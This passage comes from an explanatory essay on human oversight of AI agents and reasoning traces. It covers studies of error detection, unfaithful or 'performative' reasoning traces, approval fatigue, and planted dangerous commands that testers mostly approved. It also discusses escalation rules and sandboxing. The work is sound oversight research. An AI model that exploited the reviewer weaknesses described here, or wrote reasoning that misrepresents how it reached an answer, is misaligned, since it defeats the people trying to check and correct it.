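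The display shows the steps along a line, with suspected errors in red. Red arcs connect each suspected error to the later steps that rely on it, and grey arcs connect expressions of doubt to the earlier steps being doubted. A second panel groups the steps into sections with short summaries. Clicking on a red step shows the evidence against it.

One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, used it on a 97-step trace of an arithmetic problem. She first looked at which kinds of step had the most suspected errors. After some exploring, she went to the final answer, which the display marked as affected by an earlier error. She followed the red links back to a step where the model should have borrowed one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit. Reading the trace normally, she would have had to start at the top and work towards that step.

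The detector is much less reliable than this example suggests. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80 per cent of the wrong sentences, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a trace with ten wrong sentences would get about 26 flags. Eight would mark real errors, and two errors would go unflagged. When GPT-5 was asked to judge each sentence, it found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its flags were right.

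Chen and colleagues prefer the higher detection rate because checking a false flag takes less work than searching the whole trace. That is reasonable as long as readers keep taking flags seriously after a run of false ones. It is also unclear whether readers would still check the unflagged sentences. If they don't, they will miss any errors the detector missed.

Sixteen people then used the tool on two traces and rated it highly, giving it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The lowest score reported for the display, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant complained that when many lines crossed, they couldn't see which steps were connected. The interviews had no comparison group reading plain text and collected ratings and comments rather than counts of errors found, so they cannot show that the tool helped people catch more errors.

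### Load from the task and load from the layout

Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, suggests that better layouts would help. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and the theory divides the demands on them into two kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the task. To check the billing repair, for example, a reviewer has to understand how plans, customers and invoices relate. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as having to scroll back forty lines to find out which plan the agent meant by "the older one". A better layout can remove only the extraneous load.

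*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format designed to reduce extraneous cognitive load. The model writes its solution as self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it uses and a partial result. Readers can click on a premise to highlight where it came from. If they find a mistake, they can correct that step, and the model redoes only the steps after it.

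In an online experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each judged the answers to four school-level word problems, two of which were wrong. The new format scored higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But its users judged only 62 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 per cent for readers of the ordinary format, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Only 13 of the 37 recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, while 24 of the 43 reading ordinary text did.

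The model made each step self-contained by repeating the context, so readers did not have to search for premises, but this made the text about three times as long. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit. The study did not measure mental effort, so it does not show whether the format reduced extraneous load.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. They showed 50 people LLM outputs in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. They put one mistake into each of 42 otherwise correct traces so that they knew where the errors were. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but were better at detecting and locating errors in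 the plain steps. They also raised more false alarms on correct traces in the formats they preferred, and they trusted those formats but were not very willing to check them.

These traces averaged fewer than four steps, so their length does not explain the difficulty. One possible explanation is that readers easily agree with a plan, then check whether each step follows it instead of whether the step is true. The flowchart users who accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible may have done the same.

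This complicates the third premise of the bottleneck argument, that longer reasoning takes more work to check. Longer traces do take longer to read, as the Magentic-UI participants complained. But people also miss errors in traces short enough to read in a minute, so shortening a trace will not by itself make checking reliable.

### Does seeing the reasoning help at all?

The studies that made a comparison mainly compared different ways of showing the reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also tested people who saw only the answer. Its participants, 25 in each of five groups, had finished high school and judged AI answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The last column is the miss rate, calculated from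 the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that the full trace raised people's acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. They conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but given this difference, the full trace must have contained something that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It did not help them catch errors, however, since they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

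Only showing the arguments for and against an answer lowered the miss rate by more than one percentage point. With about 100 wrong answers in each group, the improvement over showing nothing comes to roughly six judgements and may not hold up in a larger study. The idea is still worth pursuing because it takes little effort and readers don't have to think of the best objection themselves.

People who can solve the problem themselves seem to gain even less. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), by Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged AI answers to competition-style problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. The gap is about four judgements in 152, so the justification probably made no difference.

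Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters instead of people to test many more answers. Rewriting a justification in a different style, without adding information, did not help the raters catch errors. The more accurate models tended to write justifications that made their wrong answers harder to recognise. The raters agreed only moderately with the students, so these results may not hold for people. If they do, more accurate models will make fewer mistakes, but readers will find those mistakes harder to spot.

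### Is the trace the right thing to read?

A reader may also misunderstand how the trace relates to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence led a model to write a later one. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence.

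In one problem, the model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In the trace, it wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to write about something else. A reader might naturally guess that the influence came from an earlier sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres, but removing that sentence made no difference because the model could still read the figure in the question.

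Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, each with four options. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. Taking more time did not help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI. Even the answer most participants chose was right on only about 40 per cent of the questions.

This result matters less for finding errors than for finding out why a model did something. Someone checking the model's answer about James's training can look in the question to see whether each sprint is 60 metres, without knowing what prompted the model to mention that distance.

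Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. At each step, they estimated from the model's internal activity how strongly it favoured the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on only 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58 per cent of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had already settled, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

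To test whether those later steps contributed to the answer, the researchers cut the traces short and made the model respond at that point. Answers were 7.8 percentage points more accurate after cuts at a step where the signal had settled than after cuts at a random step. Part of this gap is expected, because random cuts sometimes fall before the model has done the necessary reasoning. In a more convincing second test, replacing the text of the settled steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

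A reviewer could therefore spend a long time on paragraphs that had no effect on the answer, without being able to tell from the wording. It is less clear how often this happens when the answer is wrong, because the internal signal tracks the correct answer, which a model making a mistake may never favour. Li and colleagues also tested only modest-sized, openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

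Written reasoning contributes more to a model's answer on harder problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it wrote. They compared the probes with a second model that predicted the answer from only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model both began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

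On the hard questions, the gap between probe and reader nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remained for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Stopping each model once a probe's confidence was high cut the text by 80 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Passages where a model backtracked or revised its reasoning are a sensible place to start reading, because they appeared almost only in answers where the probes also registered a large shift.

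They are also where a reader will find errors that no longer matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models checked and revised recent steps about 19 times per trace, and that a corrected step was more likely than the original to feed into the correct final answer. A reviewer who finds a mistake halfway through therefore has to check whether the model later fixed it, and ReasonDiag's red arcs are meant to help with this. The billing agent never went back to step 4, so no change of mind would have drawn a reviewer's attention to it.

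How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on what the reader wants from it. A misleading account of the agent's reasoning doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the agent had a hidden motive. But a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right can treat the trace as an argument and check each claim, because a valid derivation of James's weekly distance is valid even if the model reached its answer some other way. If the argument is about the outside world, the reader also has to check its facts against something other than the trace, such as the shopping cart with two items in it.

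## What happens to a reviewer's attention and skill over time?

Participants in the trace experiments judged a handful of answers, and many knew that some would be wrong. A reviewer at work may go for weeks without seeing a serious error, which makes the next one easier to miss. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and the operator no longer practises the skills needed to take over, because the machinery does the ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the amount of training operators need.

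People who only monitor a system lose skill and lose track of what the system is doing. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Train drivers can suffer from it when the train normally drives itself. Researchers have also blamed it for accidents such as the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand.

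Suppose one in 200 of the actions an AI agent proposes is dangerous. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and each approval that causes no harm gives her another reason to approve the next request. Careful reading takes the same effort every time but catches a dangerous action only about once in 200 reviews. When one appears, she has to recognise it in code that she may not have worked on for months.

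A more reliable agent gives the reviewer less practice, but that does not make it more dangerous overall. If 10 of an agent's 2,000 actions are dangerous and she misses half of them, 5 get through on average. If a better agent proposes only one dangerous action in 2,000 and she misses such actions 90 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.9. Bainbridge's irony therefore does not justify choosing a worse agent, though it is a reason not to count on the human check.

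Frequent false alarms also wear down attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and considered 83 per cent of them false. It also reports that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of hospital alarms are invalid, and that staff respond more slowly to real emergencies as a result. An agent's permission prompts resemble these alarms because each one interrupts the user and almost none matter. The loss of attention that follows many routine permission requests is called approval fatigue.

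### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

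The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the automated check could block a command, the two together would have missed 110, compared with 116 for the check alone, which is a small gain for asking a person about every command. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too. The testers caught only 5 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, not 6.

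Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click through them from the start.

Fatigue within a session also explains little of the overall failure. Even when fresh, testers stopped only 17 per cent of the commands they should have stopped. If that rate had held throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking through from earlier work with agents, or may not have understood the command.

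They also had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and no real project depended on it. A programmer guarding her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. The test covered only decisions about whether to allow a single command, and did not measure who would notice a plausible but wrong repair. Anthropic gives no matching false-alarm rates, and it was testing its own product a week before making it the default for most subscribers. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is so large that the automated check is probably better than a typical user at spotting plainly dangerous commands.

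People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one group, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants allowed 40.4 per cent of these (misses) and blocked 5.9 per cent of the actions the task required (false alarms). Almost a third of the misses were approvals of a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some people might have welcomed.

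Several things may explain the better result. More than a third of the requests were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in plain language, and the decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

Yan's other groups saw fewer prompts but were no more careful. For 44 people, a model approved eight required actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who saw everything. Another 35 people set standing rules beforehand and then saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided every action. These results suggest that people do not automatically give the remaining prompts the attention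 they save, though fewer prompts may still help over a long day, when reviewers get tired.

### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Many also turn off some or all of the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs.

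Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. The plan figure shows that users of the same product still object to some plans, so they have not simply stopped paying attention. If they think harder about plans, a company would do better to ask them for one decision about the approach than for 50 about the commands.

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. If 3 per cent of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent. Users may also reject a plan without having caught a mistake, because they want a smaller change or realise on reading it that they asked for the wrong thing. They know what they want but may lack the technical knowledge to judge a command. People who ask for a plan before work starts may also have harder tasks or be more careful to begin with.

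*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user far more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of them. In one prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, and users can't tell what that code does however carefully they read the prompt.

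A plan for the billing repair might include the line "charge each customer for the newest plan only", and a programmer who knew about the customers with two offices could object. The permission prompt for the same repair might show only a file name. Researchers could find out how much of the contrast comes from attention and how much from information by planting similarly serious faults in both plans and commands and showing them to the same users.

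Users describe their attention to permission requests as selective. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read each request called it "exhausting", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

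In the survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to ration attention, but it is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. The respondents may overestimate their own care, or they may be more careful at work than paid testers are. The strategy is also hard to follow, because a person has to notice that a command deletes something before deciding to read it closely.

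Looking closely doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence of a defect. The billing repair passed every test but had this kind of hidden defect.

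Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI and heard that attention fades after repeated success. One person said that once the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Another recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A visible failure can restore attention, but the interviews do not show for how long.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

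Mitchell and colleagues argue that these effects build up over time. They say long use of AI agents weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge people need to supervise them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe this as Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, and they blame the way companies design and deploy agents, not the people who use them.

Decades of research on automation show that people who monitor a usually reliable system are slow to notice its failures and poorly prepared to take over. The evidence that AI erodes skill is newer and more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study at several medical centres that reported signs of deskilling among doctors who had used AI to examine the colon. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. They also cite evidence of reduced connectivity between brain regions in people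 writing essays with a language model. Even if that finding holds up, it comes from essay writing rather than overseeing an agent, and it doesn't show whether people miss more errors.

Most of the remaining support comes from people's own accounts. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. That is believable, but a programmer who writes code more slowly than she used to may still recognise a bad change. Mitchell and colleagues infer that the losses carry over to oversight. To test this directly, researchers would have to give the same reviewers planted errors over many months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

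The survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) at first looks like such a test. Students and staff at a German technical institute were surveyed three times over six months, during which the share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Each time, participants answered the same four mathematics problems, from "What is 20% of 150?" to finding the most profitable production plan under constraints, and said whether they had used ChatGPT. Hümmer and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 95 to 48 per cent and conclude that the bottleneck has moved from producing solutions to verifying them.

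That fall is from the easiest problem to the hardest in the final survey, not a decline over time. Across the three surveys, overall accuracy barely changed:

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| All answers correct | 75.0% (60 of 80) | 76.1% (67 of 88) | 72.3% (60 of 83) |
| Hardest problem correct | 50.0% (10 of 20) | 46.7% (7 of 15) | 47.8% (11 of 23) |

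Respondents' confidence did fall. The share who thought they could check the answer to a difficult problem was 86 per cent in the first survey, 91 in the second and 68 in the third. But people left and joined between surveys, so the later groups may have been less confident to begin with. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group, ran no significance tests, and describe the study as exploratory.

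The paper also gives two figures for the hardest problem in the third survey, 47.8 per cent correct in one table and 13.0 per cent in another. The counts of right and wrong answers support the higher one. The gap between the share who believed their answer was correct and the share who were right is 81 percentage points with the lower figure and 46 with the higher. Even 46 may be misleading, because only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether they believed their answer was correct, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered the problem.

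The more basic problem is that Hümmer and colleagues never tested whether participants could catch a faulty solution. Participants only solved problems and rated their own ability to check the answers. The results are compatible with a loss of checking skill, but are not evidence for it.

### Can poor approvals feed back into training?

Mitchell and colleagues add that a tired reviewer could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours smooth plans and confident summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the developer optimises for approval but wants careful approval.

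Mitchell and colleagues cite research that supports some links in this chain. It shows that users prefer and trust overly agreeable models, and that people can rate a conversation highly even when it leaves them with a less accurate view of reality. But they present the complete loop as a possibility and cite no case in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to oversee.

Anthropic's figures suggest that approval clicks would be a poor training signal for safety. Users approve 97 per cent of ordinary prompts, and the testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous ones. The two figures come from different groups, but if they are roughly right, an approval is very weak evidence that a command was safe. A developer can avoid much of the problem by training on whether the software works, or by auditing a sample of approvals before using them. Replacing human feedback with feedback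 from another AI system also avoids reviewer fatigue, but it removes a source of human correction.

### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose "cognitive scaffolding", support from developers and employers that keeps people thinking while they oversee agents. Some of this support is part of the software, such as a question before a risky approval, and some is part of how work is organised, such as breaks and training. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much each measure would help.

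Deliberate friction makes approval slower or more demanding. A reviewer might have to name the assumption her approval depends on before she can approve an action. Ten extra seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would take 33 minutes, which many users would avoid by turning the prompts off. Adding the delay to only the 10 riskiest prompts would take less than two minutes, but that requires a way to identify those prompts first. A question that appears often will become routine, and people will learn to type whatever answer dismisses it.

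Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first is one of the better-supported forms of friction. She commits to an answer before seeing the system's, so she cannot simply adopt it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs of this type, known as cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance on AI suggestions. This approach takes the reviewer more work, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may like such designs less.

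The experiment studied people making decisions with AI advice, and its method does not transfer directly to agents because nobody can work out a 200-step repair in advance to compare with the agent's. A reviewer could still write down beforehand what must remain true after the repair. Before seeing the billing repair, a programmer who knew the customers might write that each office must still get its own bill, and then notice that the repair breaks this rule. The exercise would not help someone who did not know about the offices.

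Planted test cases measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software already does this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. An employer could do the same with an agent's requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, by changing a prompt to show a dangerous command that is never run. If 4 of the 200 prompts a reviewer sees each day were planted, she would face 20 tests a week. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them from one who catches 14 per cent, but not from one who catches 70 per cent.

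Planting test cases may also improve reviewers' attention by making errors less rare, but the airport studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite are about measuring screeners' performance. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases and do well on tests while still missing real errors. Managers could also use the results to punish staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is workplace surveillance, and that any measure of attention may stop working once people have a reason to game it.

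Conklin and colleagues propose a related measure for security alerts on submarines. Their system would handle more alerts automatically when the crew is busy, but would still regularly send some to a person to keep them in practice. They have not yet tested it. The idea draws on research in which people monitored automation less carefully when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

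Rest and rotation are easier to introduce. Employers can enforce breaks, split long reviews among several people, or move staff between work with and without AI. Aviation regulators already limit how long flight crews may be on duty. But these measures require more trained reviewers, and each handover takes time because the new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. They also cannot fix failures that are present from the start, which made up most of the failure in Anthropic's experiment.

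Regular practice without AI is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem of lost skill, and the extra time it takes is easy to estimate. If a job takes ten hours by hand, or two hours to review when an agent does it, reviewing 20 of these jobs takes 40 hours. If the reviewer does one of the 20 herself, the total rises by 20 per cent, to 48 hours. She would probably also learn things about the work that no trace contains, such as that some customers have two offices. It is still unknown how often she would have to practise to stay good at catching an agent's errors, and an employer that sets output targets gives her a reason to skip practice.

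## Which decisions can be taken off the human reviewer?

Rest and practice may help a reviewer make better decisions. A company can also send her fewer decisions, and a short calculation shows which ones are worth her time.

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L, and the reviewer would catch a harmful action with probability q. If the agent acts without asking, the company loses pL on average. If it asks, the company pays the cost of asking, c, and still loses p(1 − q)L on average from harmful actions the reviewer misses. Asking is therefore worthwhile when pqL is greater than c.

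An action with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $10. Reviewing it saves $9 on average if the reviewer catches 90 per cent of problems, but only $1.36 if she catches 13.6 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. If her time costs $60 an hour, the review is worth doing only if it takes less than nine minutes in the first case, or 82 seconds in the second. Reviews also cause delays and can wrongly block harmless actions, which makes these limits shorter.

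Weighing costs in this way goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described how software could decide whether to act or consult its user. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the rule for language models that can consult a person who is never wrong. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent likely to be right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a senior who takes over the decision and may overturn a correct answer from the agent. If the senior is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 75 to 65 per cent.

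### Why the quantities are hard to estimate

Serious harm is rare, so its probability is hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of action causes harm less than once in 1,000 times, a company would have to observe about 3,000 such actions without any harm. Two commands of the same type may also carry very different risks.

People disagree about how bad an outcome would be. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas did, but a company that wants a single risk score still has to decide whose risk tolerance to use.

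A rule that sends the reviewer more requests may tire her and so lower her catch rate. In one of Turan's simulations, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When she had to review every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when she had to review only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that more review can make things less safe, but not how many requests a real reviewer could handle before that happens.

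A small change in the assumed catch rate can greatly change how many cases need human review. When *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, even though the agents were the same. At 80 per cent, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

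The rule is still useful for extreme cases. If an action has a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million loss, even the reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent of bad actions is worth $13.60. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of wasting a dollar, no reviewer is worth more than a cent. For most actions like these, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would not change the decision. It would change the decision for the many actions in between, and companies have several ways to reduce how many of those reach a person.

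### Approve the plan instead of each step

Asking people to approve a plan instead of its steps takes advantage of the closer scrutiny that users seem to give to plans.

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft web agent from the aquarium experiment, includes this kind of approval. The agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit, regenerate or accept, and does nothing until the user accepts. If it later needs a different plan, it has to ask again. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Magentic-UI* and call it co-planning.

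The twelve people who tried the system often edited the plan to add their own preferences, and one called co-planning their favourite part from a safety perspective. But some found that the agent did not follow their changes. Others found it excessive to have to approve a change they had asked for themselves.

Plans on three of the four benchmarks had a median of two steps. A plan to find the aquarium's prices and then calculate the saving doesn't show that the agent will invent a child's ticket price. Before the billing agent has read any code, its plan can include little more than "find and fix the double charge". A knowledgeable programmer would reject the line "charge each customer for the newest plan only", but the agent can write it only after investigating. For work like this, a company would do better to ask for approval between the investigation and the repair.

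Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much help from a user could improve the agent's results. They gave a second language model notes on how to solve each task and had it act as the user. Success on 162 general research questions rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. The agent asked for help during only 10 per cent of the tasks, but this figure understates the help it received, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks.

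### Let reversible actions through

Once Magentic-UI starts work, an "action guard" determines which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it needs approval. Scrolling never is, so it needs no approval. Clicking a button may be, so a language model checks whether each particular click needs approval.

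Half of the participants thought the system should not have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before a payment. Both views fit the escalation rule, because emptying a cart takes almost no effort. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate whose decisions also depend on how much damage an action could do. The gate blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person.

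In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) suggests asking how quickly people would notice a mistake and what would prove that the work is right, as well as how cleanly they could reverse the mistake. The billing repair is easy to undo, but people would discover its fault late, and passing tests are weak evidence that it is right.

### Limit what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can use. It reduces the possible loss without using any of the reviewer's attention. Magentic-UI runs code in isolated containers and gives the agent its own browser, without the user's saved logins. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex starts with no network access, and the operating system typically confines it to the current project. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company allows connections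 to expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep, because somebody has to configure it for each new task. A sandbox also cannot protect whatever the agent needs to change. It could keep the billing agent away from the live program and the customer database, but the agent has to edit the billing code, and the mistake is in that edit.

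### Review a sample afterwards

When software selects the cases for review, people see only the kinds of error it can recognise. Ordinary review of the remaining cases can find the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review still helped because the AI could not detect some types of error.

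If one action in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including one. A company should therefore use samples to find common faults and to estimate what its automated checks miss, but it should limit actions that could be catastrophic or require prior approval for them.

### Let the agent ask when it is unsure

An agent could apply the escalation rule itself if it could accurately estimate its chance of being wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using three leading models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished repairs an average 77 per cent chance of being correct, but only 22 per cent were.

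Subtracting 55 points from every estimate would correct the average but would not show which repairs to check. Given one correct and one faulty repair, the three models would rate the correct one higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When told to look for bugs before judging a repair, the models rated 45 per cent of faulty repairs at least 70 per cent likely to be correct, down from 72 per cent. Newer models may judge their own work better.

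Models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. Some models went ahead about half of the time when that accuracy was around 55 per cent, while others still usually asked at 90 per cent. After the researchers trained one model to calculate the expected costs, its decisions were almost all correct, but the share fell to about 84 per cent when they withheld the accuracy figure. Models can learn to weigh expected costs, but they need a reliable probability to do it well.

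Several agents may also need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask for it, or continue with work that does not depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The best order for the person to answer questions depends on all the questions waiting, so agents cannot find it by each scoring their own. In simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that people's answers are always correct and that agents know how likely a search is to succeed.

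Magentic-UI's agent asks for help only after its other attempts have failed. Its developers chose this setting by trying the system out, because they had no data on when to interrupt users. Several participants wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague. But no such setting would have helped with the billing repair, because the agent stated its assumption about customers' plans as a fact and had no uncertainty that would have prompted it to ask.

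### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods and hands most of the remaining approvals to a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which each action passes through these steps:

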